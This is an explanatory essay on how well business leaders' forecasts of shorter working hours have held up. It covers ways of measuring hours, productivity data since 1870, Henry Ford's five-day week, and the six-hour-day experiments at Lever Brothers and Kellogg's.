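# How accurate business leaders' forecasts about automation and working hours have been

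## How working hours are measured and what a forecast of them must get right

Forecasts of a shorter working week rest on the idea that machines let people produce more in each hour, so people should be able to work fewer hours. Engineers, economists, employers and journalists have made such forecasts for more than a century. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a fifteen-hour week within a hundred years, and technology executives now make similar predictions about artificial intelligence. Some employers have cut hours at their own firms, as Henry Ford did when he moved his car plants to a five-day week in 1926, but a forecaster has to predict what millions of employers and workers will choose.

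In both Britain and the United States, the average worker worked about 40 percent fewer hours a year in 2000 than in 1870 and produced far more per hour. But the fall was uneven, and some of it came from holidays and part-time jobs, which a forecast about the "working week" leaves out, so judging a forecast starts with deciding which hours to count.

### Weekly, annual and lifetime hours

Weekly hours are the average paid hours in a week, calculated per job or per worker. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *The Employment Situation* (2026), put the average workweek in October 2026 at 34.4 hours in private firms outside farming and 40.5 hours in manufacturing. The Bureau takes these figures from employers' payroll records and counts people once for each job they hold. Someone who works 25 hours in a shop and 15 in a bar adds two jobs averaging 20 hours to the data, but works 40 hours in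 total. If more people take second jobs, the payroll average can therefore fall even while people work longer. The Bureau also runs a separate survey of households, in which it counts each person once.

Part-time work has a similar effect. When a shop with one employee on 40 hours hires a second on 20, its average week drops from 40 hours to 30, although the first employee still works 40. About 27.5 million Americans worked part time in October 2026, roughly one in six of the employed, and 4.8 million of them wanted full-time hours. Britain had about 8.8 million part-time workers in January 2026, according to *United Kingdom Average Weekly Hours* from the data service Trading Economics. *Labour Stats*, from the personal-finance site NimbleFins, gives an average of 31.8 hours a week for all British workers in late 2025 and 36.6 for full-timers. A forecast of a 32-hour week would therefore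 be about right for all workers but too low for full-timers.

Annual hours, the average hours worked per worker in a year, reflect both part-time work and holidays. The payroll workweek includes paid leave, so an extra week of paid holiday leaves it unchanged. For its productivity statistics, the Bureau of Labor Statistics removes paid time off from the payroll figures and adds an estimate of off-the-clock work (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). In *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds* (2005), the economic historians Huberman and Minns attributed 45 percent of the gap between German and American annual hours in 2000 to Germany's longer holidays, about 5 percent to its shorter workweek, and the rest to differences in who had paid work.

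Both measures divide by the number of workers, which hides changes in how many people work. *A Century of Work and Leisure* (Ramey and Francis, 2009) reconstructs how Americans spent their time from 1900 to 2005. Weekly hours per worker fell from 53 to under 38. Weekly paid hours per person aged 14 and over fell much less, from 27.7 to 23.0, mainly because women moved into paid jobs. Among people aged 25 to 54, counting those without a job as zero, men's average fell from 49.4 hours a week to 36.8, while women's rose from 7.9 to 26.1. For men and women combined, average paid hours in that age range were slightly higher in 2005 than in 1900. Women's housework fell from about 50 hours a week to 31, while men's rose from about 4 to 17.

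Lifetime hours, the hours a person can expect to work over a whole life, depend on schooling, retirement and longevity, and much of the century's change was in these. Americans aged 14 to 17 averaged 20.7 hours of paid work a week in 1900 and 2.9 in 2005, but their time in school and on homework rose from 6.3 hours to 24. Among people over 65, paid work fell from 19.3 hours to 4.2. Ramey and Francis estimate that an American born in 2000 will have about 143,000 hours of leisure after the age of 14, compared with 96,000 for one born in 1890, if leisure at each age stays at its 2005 level. Almost all of the gain comes from living longer. As a share of all the time a person has, leisure rises only from 23.5 to 25.6 percent.

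Reporting errors affect all of these figures. Household surveys rely on memory, and people with long or irregular weeks tend to report more hours than a diary of the same days would show. Constant overreporting makes the level too high without changing the trend, but if overreporting grows over time, it can hide a real fall in hours. Older sources often give scheduled factory hours, which overstate the hours people worked. In American manufacturing in 1900, the scheduled week was about 59 hours and the actual week about 53.

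Which workers are counted changes the starting point by a similar amount. An older series that covers only private employees outside farming puts the 1900 workweek at 58.5 hours. Ramey and Francis put it at 53 for the whole economy because they include farm workers, who averaged 46 hours a week over the year, and government employees, who averaged 36. Those two groups made up 40 percent of American workers at the time. Measuring the century's decline from the factory week gives the largest fall because factory workers had the longest hours in the economy.

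### Hours and productivity since 1870

Huberman and Minns compiled weekly and annual hours for fourteen countries. Their figures for Britain and the United States run as follows.

| Year | UK, weekly hours | US, weekly hours | UK, annual hours | US, annual hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 56.9 | 62.0 | 2,755 | 3,096 |
| 1913 | 56.0 | 58.3 | 2,656 | 2,900 |
| 1929 | 47.0 | 48.0 | 2,257 | 2,316 |
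| 1938 | 48.6 | 37.3 | 2,200 | 1,756 |
| 1950 | 45.7 | 42.4 | 2,112 | 2,008 |
| 1980 | 40.0 | 39.1 | 1,758 | 1,853 |
| 2000 | 42.0 (men), 38.9 (women) | 43.3 (men), 37.2 (women) | 1,653 | 1,878 |

The weekly columns cover only full-time workers. The annual columns do too until 1938, but from 1950 they divide total hours by the number of workers, including part-timers. This change makes the long decline in hours look somewhat steeper than it was for full-time workers. Huberman and Minns compared the two methods for Denmark and found that the annual figures differed by 17 hours in 1950 and 161 hours in 2000.

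Before the First World War, annual hours fell by less than 0.2 percent a year in both Britain and the United States. Between 1913 and 1929 they fell by about 1 percent a year in Britain and 1.4 percent a year in the United States, which accounts for more than a third of the British decline from 1870 to 2000 and nearly half of the American one. The American figure for 1938 is low because firms spread scarce work over more people during the Depression, and American hours had risen back above 2,000 by 1950. From 1950 to 2000, British hours fell by about 0.5 percent a year. American hours fell by little more than 0.1 percent a year, and in 2000 they were slightly above their 1980 level.

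The way working hours fell also changed. According to Our World in Data, Americans typically worked eight hours a day, five days a week by 1940, and later cuts came largely through holidays, sick days, personal leave and earlier retirement. Oisín Gilmore, writing for the OECD, likewise attributes the long decline to both more days off and a much shorter week. Between 1870 and 2000, annual holidays rose from 14 days to 32.5 in Britain and from 4 to 20 in the United States. Weekly and annual hours can move in opposite directions, as in Britain between 1929 and 1938, when the full-time week lengthened but annual hours fell as paid holidays spread.

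Average weekly hours have barely changed in recent years. According to Trading Economics' *United States Average Weekly Hours*, the American payroll workweek has stayed between 33.7 and 35.0 hours since 2006, including during a financial crisis and a pandemic. In Britain, the average for all workers fell by 24 minutes in the ten years to late 2025, and the full-time average fell by about an hour.

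Ramey and Francis put American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, in 2005 at 9.2 times its 1900 level and 5.6 times its 1930 level. These ratios imply growth of about 1.7 percent a year from 1900 to 1930 and 2.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2005. American hours thus fell fastest when productivity was growing more slowly, and nearly stopped falling during the faster growth that followed. British output per hour also multiplied, but more slowly.

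The Bureau of Labor Statistics has tracked output per hour in American businesses outside farming continuously since 1947. Growth has averaged 2.1 percent a year, enough to multiply output per hour about fivefold by 2026. It slowed to 1.5 percent a year between late 2007 and late 2019 and has since returned to 2.1 percent. The Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the same figure for the year to the third quarter of 2026. Single quarters are a poor guide, since the annualised rate was 1.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 3.6 percent in the third, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) for the third-quarter figure.

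### The four steps from a machine to a shorter week

A forecast that some technology will shorten working hours makes four assumptions, whether or not the forecaster spells them out:

1. The technology arrives. It works, and enough workplaces adopt it by the date named.
2. It raises labour productivity across the economy.
3. People take part of the gain as time and not as income.
4. Someone changes the schedule: an employer, a union, a legislature, or workers who move to jobs with shorter hours.

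People can easily overestimate how much adopting a machine raises productivity across the economy. Suppose a machine doubles output per hour in tasks that fill a tenth of all working time. The economy can then produce the same output in 95 percent of the hours, a productivity gain of about 5 percent. Someone visiting the workplaces that use the machine would see output per hour double and might well expect a larger gain across the economy.

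Many famous predictions stop at that point. They are capacity statements, claims about how few hours would be enough to produce a given output. "Four hours a day would supply everything we now consume" can be true for decades while everyone keeps working eight. A forecast of working hours has to predict how people will use that capacity.

Changes in work schedules often have more immediate causes than technology. In Belgium, universal male suffrage in 1893 led to a series of laws that cut the workweek. The International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, promoted the eight-hour day as a common standard, and by the 1920s weekly hours in the countries that Huberman and Minns studied had converged on about 48. Schedules can also change without a gain in productivity, and such changes may not last. France legislated shorter hours in the 1930s, and its full-time week fell from 48 hours in 1929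 to 39 in 1938, then rose to 44.8 by 1950. Workers sometimes reject a new schedule. In the 1930s, some American firms offered four-day weeks in place of longer holidays, but their employees preferred the customary five and a half days.

A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and the date it refers to. The horizon matters because machines take years to spread, laws take years to pass, and a small yearly error grows large over half a century.

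### The leisure share

A short formula ties productivity to hours:

H(T) = H(0) × exp(−s × g × T)

H(0) is the number of hours people work today, and H(T) is the number they work after T years. The letter g stands for yearly productivity growth, with 2 percent written as 0.02. The letter s is the leisure share, the fraction of the productivity gain that people take as shorter hours rather than higher income. The function exp describes continuous compound growth, and the minus sign turns that growth into decline. Hours therefore shrink at a compound yearly rate equal to the leisure share times productivity growth, while output per worker grows at the remaining rate, (1 − s) × g.

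A hypothetical baker makes 10 loaves an hour and works 40 hours a week, producing 400 loaves. If productivity grows by 2 percent a year for 30 years, the baker will then make about 18 loaves an hour. With a leisure share of zero, the baker still works 40 hours and makes 729 loaves. With a leisure share of one, the baker makes the same 400 loaves in 22 hours. With a share of a quarter, the week shrinks to about 34 hours and output rises to about 627 loaves. A capacity statement would give the 22-hour figure, but the machinery does not determine which of the three outcomes occurs.

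Economists who study the long decline in working hours use the same form. Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, found that across countries and over the long run hours fall by a little under 0.5 percent a year, which halves them in about 150 years. In slides with the same title, Boppart, Krusell and Olsson (2017) write the ratio of next year's hours to this year's as productivity growth raised to a fixed negative power, which serves as the leisure share. If productivity grows by 2 percent a year, their rate of decline implies a leisure share of just under a quarter. The American annual hours in the table imply a leisure share of roughly a fifth for the twentieth century, which is probably a little too high because the method changed in 1950. For 1950 to 2000 alone, they imply about 0.06.

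A weakness of the formula is that it treats the whole gain as available for workers to divide between time and money. If part of it goes to profits, workers have less to divide. In the second quarter of 2026, workers received 52.8 percent of American nonfarm business output as pay and benefits, the lowest share since the series began in 1947.

### Income and substitution effects

A rise in hourly pay affects working hours in two opposing ways. People can afford more of everything, including free time, so they tend to work less; economists call this the income effect. Each free hour also means giving up more pay, so people tend to work more; this is the substitution effect. Someone whose pay goes from $20 to $30 an hour can earn the old weekly income in two thirds of the time, but taking a four-hour afternoon off now means giving up $120 instead of $80. The leisure share is positive, meaning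 that people take part of the raise as free time, only when the income effect is stronger.

The evidence suggests that it has been slightly stronger. Using some 20,000 wage and hours records from 1870 to 1900, Huberman and Minns found that a 10 percent higher wage went with a workweek about 1 percent shorter for men, or roughly 35 minutes. If pay keeps pace with productivity, that implies a leisure share of about 0.1, not counting any extra holidays. Their estimates for 1970 to 2000 are about half as large in comparable industries and close to zero across all sectors.

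Boppart and Krusell also conclude that the income effect slightly outweighs the substitution effect, and they treat the United States after 1945, where hours showed no net fall, as a striking exception. Ramey and Francis instead conclude that the two effects roughly cancel, because American leisure per person rose by about 10 percent between 1900 and 2005 while productivity rose by 820 percent. Much of the disagreement comes from the unit each pair uses. A married man's shorter week looks like a strong income effect if one ignores the paid hours his wife took on over the same decades. Ramey and Francis therefore argue that the household is the better unit, and they find little or no trend in leisure for American households in their prime working years.

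## Henry Ford and the five-day week

Henry Ford came closest to being right among the business leaders who have predicted shorter hours. In September 1926 he put his company's plants on a five-day, 40-hour week and predicted that the rest of American industry would do the same, which most of it did within about twenty years.

### The announcements of 1922 and 1926

The company announced the five-day week more than four years before it became general policy. In March 1922 Edsel Ford, Henry's son and the company's president, told the press that a 40-hour week was practical and that the plants could maintain their output, according to the Library of Congress' *40 Hours, 5 Days*. He expected the plan to require more machinery and 3,000 more men, and warned that the company could not introduce it all at once.

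Workers were to bear part of the cost of the shorter week. Literary Digest's *Henry Ford's Five-Day Week* (1922), a round-up of newspaper comment, reports that existing workers kept their minimum of $6 a day and new ones started at $5. At $6 a day, a five-day week paid $30, down from $36 for six days. A West Virginia newspaper thought most of the men would rather work the sixth day than lose a sixth of their earnings. Other editors welcomed the plan as a way to share jobs with Detroit's unemployed. The New York Herald suspected that Ford would get as many cars as before from a smaller payroll.

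Ford announced the company-wide five-day week on 25 September 1926 and explained it to the journalist Samuel Crowther in an interview that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1926) reprinted that December. The new week was 40 hours with no overtime, and it applied to Ford's mines and lumber operations as well as the car plants, but not to the company's railroad. The fewer than 1 percent of workers whose jobs could not stop at weekends would get two other days off in a row. Newspapers of the time disagreed about when the schedule had begun. The Library of Congress cites one report that some departments had worked five days a week since July and another that put the start in February.

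Ford then forecast that the whole country would adopt the five-day week, which he said was "bound to come through all industry". In 1926 he opposed a law to impose it because he thought some industries were not ready. He believed, without naming a year, that the practice would be common enough to make universal "within a comparatively short time".

### Ford's reasons and the evidence for them

Ford's first reason was that the plants could produce at least as much in five days as in six. Going from 48 hours to 40 without losing output requires a 20 percent rise in output per hour. Ford credited this to men coming back fresh from two days off and to the pressure of a shorter week, which forced managers to find better methods.

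The evidence came from the company's own trials. For three or four years, many departments had worked five days for five days' pay, returning to six whenever they were especially busy. Comparing the same department on both schedules is a sensible test, and few employers had similar evidence. But busy and slack weeks differ in more than their length, and the company was improving its machinery throughout. Ford also gave no production figures, so nobody outside the company could check the claim. The company's earlier experiment, the five-dollar day of 1914, is better documented. *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* examined it and found significant gains in productivity and profits.

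Output could still plausibly have stayed the same, though perhaps not because workers had Saturdays off. In the same issue that carried the interview, the Bureau reported that output per hour had risen by about 60 percent in iron and steel between 1914 and 1925, and had more than tripled in rubber tyres. At that pace, a manufacturer could make up for the lost eight hours within a few years even if rest did not make workers more productive.

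Some of Ford's harshest critics accepted the output claim but objected to who would benefit. Lewis argued in *Karl Marx on Fordism* (1926), published in the communist Daily Worker, that work on Ford's assembly lines was too intense to keep up for longer hours, so two days of rest let the company get more out of each worker. The Spectator (1926) repeated a Daily Telegraph correspondent's similar point that Ford was not raising piece rates, so men would have to work harder to earn the same money, while the company saved half a day's overheads. The magazine still thought a free Saturday was worth the extra effort.

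Ford's second reason was that shorter hours would increase demand. He argued that people with more free time want more clothes, food and travel, and that a worker who is in the factory from dawn until dusk has little use for a car. This was an unusual argument for shorter hours because Ford expected the extra buying to require more production and therefore more work. A car maker sells most of its cars to people who work for other firms, so Ford would gain many customers this way only if those firms cut hours too.

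The demand argument also fails if the shorter week cuts pay. The Utah newspaper editorial *How Much Speed?* pointed out that a man with more time to spend money cannot spend more of it on five days' wages. Ford had promised six days' pay for five days' work, but "according to merit". When Crowther asked whether the $6 daily minimum would rise to a little over $7, which would keep the weekly minimum at $36, Ford replied that the company was still working out the wage schedules. The press cable in the Otago Daily Times' *The Hours of Labour* (1926) left out the merit condition and said that pay would not fall.

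A second Utah editorial, *Another Ford Fallacy*, reported that only a small percentage of workers had received raises, and that those raises were less than a full day's pay. It attributed the change entirely to falling sales, saying that the plants had worked five days a week since early in the year because Ford could not sell six days' worth of cars, while Chevrolet, Dodge and Essex were gaining. The editorial also complained that Ford had stopped advertising in country weeklies, so its writer may have had a grievance. But The Spectator, which had no such stake, also pointed to stronger competition and slower growth in the car market.

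Weak sales probably explain the timing of the five-day week better than they explain the policy. The company had announced the aim in 1922, and it kept the schedule when demand returned. Ford ended production of the Model T, and the historian Douglas Brinkley recounts that the launch of the Model A in 1927 drew more than ten million people to dealerships. In February 1928, with the plants under pressure to build the new car, Ford said that the five-day week with six days' pay would stay, according to the Auckland Star's *Ford's Plan* (1928). Like the output claim, this rests on Ford's word, without payroll figures to confirm it.

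### What other employers expected

Some employers closed on Saturdays before Ford did. The Bureau found that almost a third of workers in men's clothing already had a five-day week in 1926, as did about two thirds of those in paper box-board mills. Among 764,596 union members in 66 cities, 4.7 percent had it all year, mostly in the building trades. Some of these schedules kept the same weekly hours. Jenkins Bros., a Connecticut valve maker, fitted the old 48 hours into five days after its workers voted for the change. The five-day week was rare in heavy industry, covering 3.5 percent of workers in foundries and machine shops and 2.1 percent in iron and steel.

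Most large employers thought the five-day week should stay rare. Elbert Gary, chairman of the United States Steel Corporation, told the New York Times in October 1926 that it was impractical in steel and probably everywhere else. He argued that workers would want six days' pay, which employers could not afford and customers would refuse to cover, and that European competitors would still be working six days. He also quoted the Bible's "Six days shalt thou labor".

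The National Association of Manufacturers published similar statements from company presidents that month. Charles Cheney of Cheney Bros. in Connecticut thought no "sober-minded man" could believe that a shorter week would produce the same output, and warned against drawing lessons from a short period of unusual prosperity. He blamed British unions' restrictions on output for Britain's economic troubles and expected them to end in the breakdown of the British Empire.

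Fayette Plumb, who ran a manufacturing firm in Philadelphia and St. Louis, reasoned more carefully. Plumb wrote that if the move from 48 hours to 40 were gradual, better machines and management might make up for the lost time, but living standards would not rise as much as they otherwise would. Workers would be taking a large leisure share, as defined earlier. Output per hour would take about eleven years to rise by the 20 percent needed to make up for the lost hours, at the 1.7 percent yearly growth that Ramey and Francis's figures imply for 1900 to 1930. Americans later made this trade, accepting a smaller rise in living standards in return for a shorter week.

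Daniel Seligman wrote in *Fortune* in 1954 that Ford had been "almost alone among businessmen" in favouring the five-day week. The others mainly objected that it would cost too much, that workers would not know what to do with their free time, and that scripture supported a six-day week. Ecological Headstand's *Fortune and the Four-day Workweek* (2015) reproduces the article, which discussed the prospects for a four-day week.

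The cost objection failed because it treated output per hour as fixed. Paying six days' wages for five days' work raises hourly labour costs by 20 percent at first, but steel makers had increased output per hour by three times that much over the previous eleven years. Gary had made the same mistake in June 1923, when, according to Radnik's *Gary on 12-Hour Day in the Steel Industry* (1923), he called it inopportune to end the twelve-hour day, citing cost, a shortage of labour and the Bible. US Steel adopted the eight-hour day that year after heavy pressure from President Harding.

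Ford had some evidence about leisure. After introducing the five-dollar day, the company watched how its men used their time and money. A few spent the extra pay on drink or took a second job on the night shift elsewhere, but within a few years the company judged most of this supervision unnecessary. The appeal to scripture was a moral claim that records of hours or output could not test.

### How 40 hours became the standard

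The five-day week spread slowly at first. The economic historian Robert Whaples counts 32 large establishments that had adopted it by 1920 and at least 262 by 1927. About 400,000 Americans worked five days a week in 1927, more than half of them at Ford. Average scheduled hours in manufacturing fell only slightly, from 51.1 a week in 1923 to 50.6 in 1929.

Unions were pressing for the same change. In October 1926 the American Federation of Labor, the main union federation, voted for a gradual shortening of hours but set no target. According to the press cable *Shorter Hours*, its president, William Green, said that the clothing, building, mining and car industries were ready. He added that unions would not accept lower wages, and would accept a shorter week only if productivity rose. By December, according to a second cable also headed *Shorter Hours*, Green was predicting that the shorter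 week would spread to all industries. Some in the unions also thought shorter hours were a more secure gain than higher wages. Budish (1928), in *Wages and the Five Day Week*, argued that rising prices and rising output had eroded most of labour's wage gains, while workers had kept every cut in hours.

The Depression then shortened working hours more widely than Ford or the unions had. Employers who had too little work divided it among their workers, and by 1932 about half of them had shortened hours. Walter Teagle, who had temporarily left the presidency of Standard Oil of New Jersey to run a national "Share the Work" campaign, predicted that more than 20 million Americans would soon be on a five-day week or its equivalent, according to *Five-Day Week*. Some firms went further, including Kellogg's, which adopted a six-hour day. In one series that Whaples reproduces, the average manufacturing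 week fell from 48.0 hours in 1929 to 34.4 in 1934.

Many in Washington wanted a workweek shorter than 40 hours. *Hours of Work in American Industry* (1938) records that the union federation blamed rising productivity for unemployment and called for a law setting a 30-hour week. The Senate passed a 30-hour bill in 1933 by 53 votes to 30. President Roosevelt first supported the idea but backed away after business leaders warned of disastrous results, and he chose industry codes instead. The codes' administrator planned a 35-hour week for every industry, but about half of the workers under the codes ended up with 40 hours and nearly 40 percent with more.

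After the Supreme Court struck down the codes, Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938. Nilsson (2026), in *To the Weekend on Its 100th Birthday*, describes its limit as a maximum week, but employers could exceed it if they paid time and a half for the extra hours. The threshold was 44 hours in the first year, 42 in the second and 40 from 1940. At 40 hours, an employer who wanted the old 48-hour week had to pay for 52 hours, about 8 percent more. Factories paid this modest penalty during the Second World War, when the average manufacturing week reached 44.2 hours.

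According to Nilsson, the Act at first covered only about a fifth of workers. Manufacturing workers already averaged 37.6 hours a week in 1940, so the Act cannot have caused the fall in hours. Its larger effect probably came later, when full employment returned and overtime pay gave employers a reason to settle near 40 hours instead of going back to 48.

### Foresight and the power to set hours

Ford's two claims of 1926 should be judged separately. The company itself decided to adopt the five-day week in its plants, so the policy's success shows little about Ford's skill as a forecaster. Even with full control of the schedule, the company took four years to do what Edsel Ford had announced.

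Ford was right that industry as a whole would adopt the five-day week, but mostly wrong about how it would happen. He expected prosperity to bring the shorter week as well-run firms discovered that it was profitable. Instead, the average factory week barely changed during three more years of prosperity, and mass unemployment then shortened it considerably. Ford also expected the law to confirm what industry had already learned for itself. This partly happened in 1938, although the codes of 1933 had shown that many employers still kept longer weeks when they could.

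Unlike most other employers, Ford did see that industry could afford the change. Whaples reports a survey in which more than 80 percent of economic historians attributed the fall in factory hours before the Depression mainly to economic growth and the higher wages it brought, and about two thirds rejected the view that unions were the main cause. Growth made a 40-hour week affordable by 1940, but it did not determine when a shorter week would be adopted or whether it would be 40 hours instead of 35 or 44.

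Control over a large workforce does not explain why Ford was right and others were wrong. Gary and Cheney also set hours in their own firms, and Green, who did not set any firm's hours, made nearly the same forecast as Ford within three months. Ford's control did let him put some 200,000 workers on the new schedule at once, which gave other employers and unions a large example to point to. Nobody has measured how much that example sped up the change.

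In the same interview, Ford also predicted that the next cut in working hours would probably shorten the day rather than the week. A century later, the eight-hour day is still standard.

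## The six-hour day at Lever Brothers and Kellogg's

Two other industrialists wanted to go further than Ford by cutting the working day to six hours. The British soap maker William Lever, who became Lord Leverhulme in 1917, announced a six-hour day for his factory at Port Sunlight, near Liverpool, but union opposition stopped it. W. K. Kellogg introduced one in 1930 at his cereal plant in Battle Creek, Michigan, where some departments kept it for more than fifty years. Leverhulme expected the six-hour day to spread slowly but surely, and Kellogg's managers expected it to transform industry. It has not become standard in Britain or the United States.

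### Leverhulme's two-shift argument

A factory owner pays rent, interest, depreciation, local taxes and managers' salaries whether the machines run for eight hours a day or twelve. In 1917 Leverhulme therefore suggested running them for twelve hours with two six-hour shifts, according to the Dominion's *Six-Hour Shifts* (1917). Workers would earn the same for six hours as they had for eight.

In 1918, Leverhulme gave the example of a factory that makes 1,000 items in a 48-hour week and spends £1,000 on overheads and £1,000 on wages. He left out raw materials because their cost rises in proportion to output.

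| Schedule | Items a week | Overheads | Wages | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 48-hour shift | 1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 | £2.00 |
| Two 36-hour shifts, same output per hour | 1,500 | £1,000 | £2,000 | £2.00 |
| Two 36-hour shifts, same output per worker | 2,000 | £1,000 | £2,000 | £1.50 |

If people work no faster than before, the cost per item stays at £2, so the employer loses nothing and each worker gains twelve free hours a week. If rested workers make as much in 36 hours as they used to make in 48, the cost falls by a quarter. Leverhulme wanted to give workers part of that saving as a bonus and customers the rest as lower prices.

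He recommended the change only where overheads at least equalled wages, according to *The Six-Hour Day, and other Industrial Questions* (1918), The Spectator's review of his collected addresses. If workers got no faster, two shifts would raise the cost per item from £1.50 to about £1.67 with overheads of £500, but cut it from £3 to £2.67 with overheads of £2,000. Two shifts would cut costs at any level of overheads if rested workers matched their old output. Leverhulme believed that overheads were at least double wages in most factories, but he thought farms used too little machinery to adopt the six-hour day yet.

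Matching eight hours' output in six requires workers to produce a third more per hour. Leverhulme cited wartime trials with women making aluminium fuse parts. When their nominal day fell from twelve hours to ten, their weekly output rose by 11 percent. At eight and a half hours, it was 9 percent above the starting level, and none of the women worked a six-hour day. *The Day's Work*, a New Zealand newspaper article of November 1919, described workers whose hourly output rose by 27 percent but whose weekly output fell by 7 percent. Those figures imply that their hours fell by about 27 percent, close to the cut Leverhulme proposed.

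By then Leverhulme himself was more cautious. In *Education and Commerce*, a speech to a Toronto business audience, Leverhulme (1919) said he knew of no case in which automatic machinery had produced as much in eight hours as in ten. His case for the six-hour day now relied mainly on running the machines for longer.

However, longer running time justifies adding a second shift, not shortening the shifts. In Leverhulme's example, two shifts of 48 hours a week would also make 2,000 items for £3,000, or £1.50 each, without anyone working faster. He replied that running mills for longer had failed in Russia, where a mill with two shifts ran for 132 hours a week and produced barely more per spindle than an English mill running for 60. But each Russian shift worked about 66 hours, so the comparison is little guide to how two 48-hour shifts would perform. *The Day's Work* warned that British firms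 on two six-hour shifts might be unable to compete with foreign firms on two shifts of seven and a half hours.

### What happened at Port Sunlight

Newspapers reported the six-hour day at Port Sunlight before it existed. In March 1918 a press cable reported that Lever Brothers "are introducing" it, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *A Six-Hour Day* (1918). A year later Leverhulme told shareholders that the firm had resolved to adopt it and would start as soon as it could make the arrangements.

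The Wanganui Herald's *36 Hours Week* (1919) gives the timetable for the six-hour day. The morning shift would work from 7 to 1.15 with a fifteen-minute break. The afternoon shift wanted Saturday afternoons free, so it would work its 36 hours over five days, finishing at 9 p.m. on most of them. Half the workers would therefore have worked about seven and a quarter hours a day. Everyone would have received the same pay as for 48 hours.

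In Toronto that December, Leverhulme said the unions had opposed the plan at once because they would not accept two shifts. He put union membership at 85 percent of English labour and said he could not force the change. He was waiting for the unions to see that higher output would pay for higher wages. This is the employer's account, and workers had an obvious reason to object to an afternoon shift that ended at nine in the evening.

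The plan apparently never went into operation. A 1920 British law, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, allowed the government to authorise two-shift work for women and young people only if the employer and a majority of the workers applied together. The plan also needed customers for at least 50% more output. Leverhulme had counted on years of strong demand to replace stocks run down by the war, but the post-war boom ended in 1920.

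In an article that the New Zealand Times (1919) reprinted, he forecast that four six-hour shifts a day would end unemployment across the country and quadruple factory output. Output would quadruple only if each six-hour shift produced as much as an eight-hour one and people bought everything the factories made. He also wanted people aged 14 to 30 to spend the two hours saved each day on compulsory education and training, so younger workers would have gained no free time.

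The Manawatu Herald's *Shorter Hours and Copartnership* (1919) said that Leverhulme's experience and example made his arguments much stronger. Both did make his cost calculations more credible, but he still needed a union's consent to introduce two shifts. Ford did not need such consent to put his plants on a five-day week.

An American factory later did move from one nine-hour shift to two six-hour shifts. Best (1934) studied the change for the US Women's Bureau in *A Study of a Change From One Shift of 9 Hours*. Historians know much more about the six-hour day at Kellogg's, which used four shifts.

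### Four shifts at Kellogg's

On 1 December 1930 Kellogg's replaced its three eight-hour shifts with four six-hour shifts in most of the Battle Creek plant. The plant already ran day and night, stopping for only 24 hours a week, so Kellogg could not gain the extra running time that Leverhulme had wanted. Kellogg mainly wanted to create jobs during the Depression, and covering a day with six-hour shifts takes a third more people.

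The best evidence from the early years is a Women's Bureau report, *A Study of a Change from 8 to 6 Hours of Work* (Best, 1933). The bureau did not name the plant, but the historian Benjamin Hunnicutt identifies it as Kellogg's in *Kellogg's Six-Hour Day* (1992). The average number of women on the payroll rose 39 percent, from 298 just before the change to 415 shortly after it.

Workers paid for part of the shorter day through lower earnings. Kellogg's raised women's hourly rates by 12.5 percent at the start and brought the total rise to 25 percent a year later. Six hours at the higher rate paid the same as seven and a half at the old one, so a woman on basic pay still earned about 6 percent less than she had for eight hours. Women on evening and night shifts also lost a small premium. Best compared the pay records of 196 women from September 1930 and April 1932 and found that 77 percent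 earned less at the later date, most of them by 10 to 20 percent. The company guaranteed men at least $4 a day and raised the minimum to $4.50 in 1935.

Of the 249 women who had worked both schedules at the plant and gave a preference, 77 percent still preferred the six-hour day. They mainly wanted more time for housework or leisure. Of the 46 women in the whole survey who did not prefer six hours, 39 mentioned lower earnings.

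Kellogg's said that after five years its overhead costs were down 25 percent and its labour costs 10 percent, according to Love Your Work's *Kellogg's 6-Hour Day*, a podcast summary of Hunnicutt's later book on the plant. The company also told a newspaper in 1935 that its production costs had fallen, as HCAMag's *You wouldn't guess which huge corporation paid staff eight hours' wages* reports. If the labour figure means cost per unit, output per hour must have risen by about 39 percent, because hourly rates were 25 percent higher.

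Shorter hours probably account for only part of such a rise. Kellogg improved its machinery and working methods at the same time, dropped meal breaks, closed its cafeteria and moved people to jobs that suited them better. Reduced tiredness does not seem to have been the main cause. Among women doing the same work as before, 56 percent told Best's interviewers that they were as tired after six hours as after eight, while 25 percent said they were less tired and 19 percent said they were more tired. Kellogg also advertised the plan in full-page newspaper notices, so it had a reason to present its results favourably.

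### How the six-hour day ended

Relations between the company and its workers changed after the workers formed a union in the late 1930s. The union wanted time and a half for any work beyond six hours, so an eight-hour day would have cost nine hours' pay. In 1938 the company proposed 40-hour weeks for busy periods, and overtime gradually replaced the production bonus that had rewarded everyone for higher output. Senior workers had first claim on the overtime, which gave them a reason to want longer hours. Kellogg had also handed over the running of the company to a Chicago banker who did not share his enthusiasm for shorter hours.

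The Kellogg's plant returned to eight-hour shifts in 1943 because the government wanted longer hours for the war. When the war ended, managers encouraged workers to stay on eight hours, but in 1946 the workers voted 1,477 to 440 for the six-hour day. The union's figures, which Hunnicutt found in its archive, show that 87 percent of the women and 71 percent of the men voted for it.

The company then let individual departments change their hours. According to Love Your Work, half of the men were working eight hours by 1947. Managers increasingly placed women, older men and disabled workers in the six-hour departments, which people at the plant began to call "girls' departments". In the 1970s some women, with the help of a local women's rights group, objected that the short shift kept them out of full-time jobs.

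By 1957 only about a quarter of Kellogg's workers still had six-hour shifts, and the share stayed near that level into the 1980s. In 1984 the company threatened to move jobs to other cities unless the remaining departments accepted eight-hour shifts, and that December they voted to accept. The last six-hour shifts ended in 1985, according to AbeBooks' description of Hunnicutt's book.

### Why Kellogg's gave it up

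An employer that pays for insurance and pensions per worker saves money by having fewer people work longer hours. For example, a worker who earned $1 an hour plus $8 a week in benefits would cost $1.20 an hour over a 40-hour week and about $1.27 over a 30-hour week, or 5.6 percent more. Leverhulme's overheads came from machines, so a second shift spread them over more output, whereas each additional worker adds to the cost of benefits. Kellogg's already ran its machines around the clock, so it could not offset this cost by running them longer.

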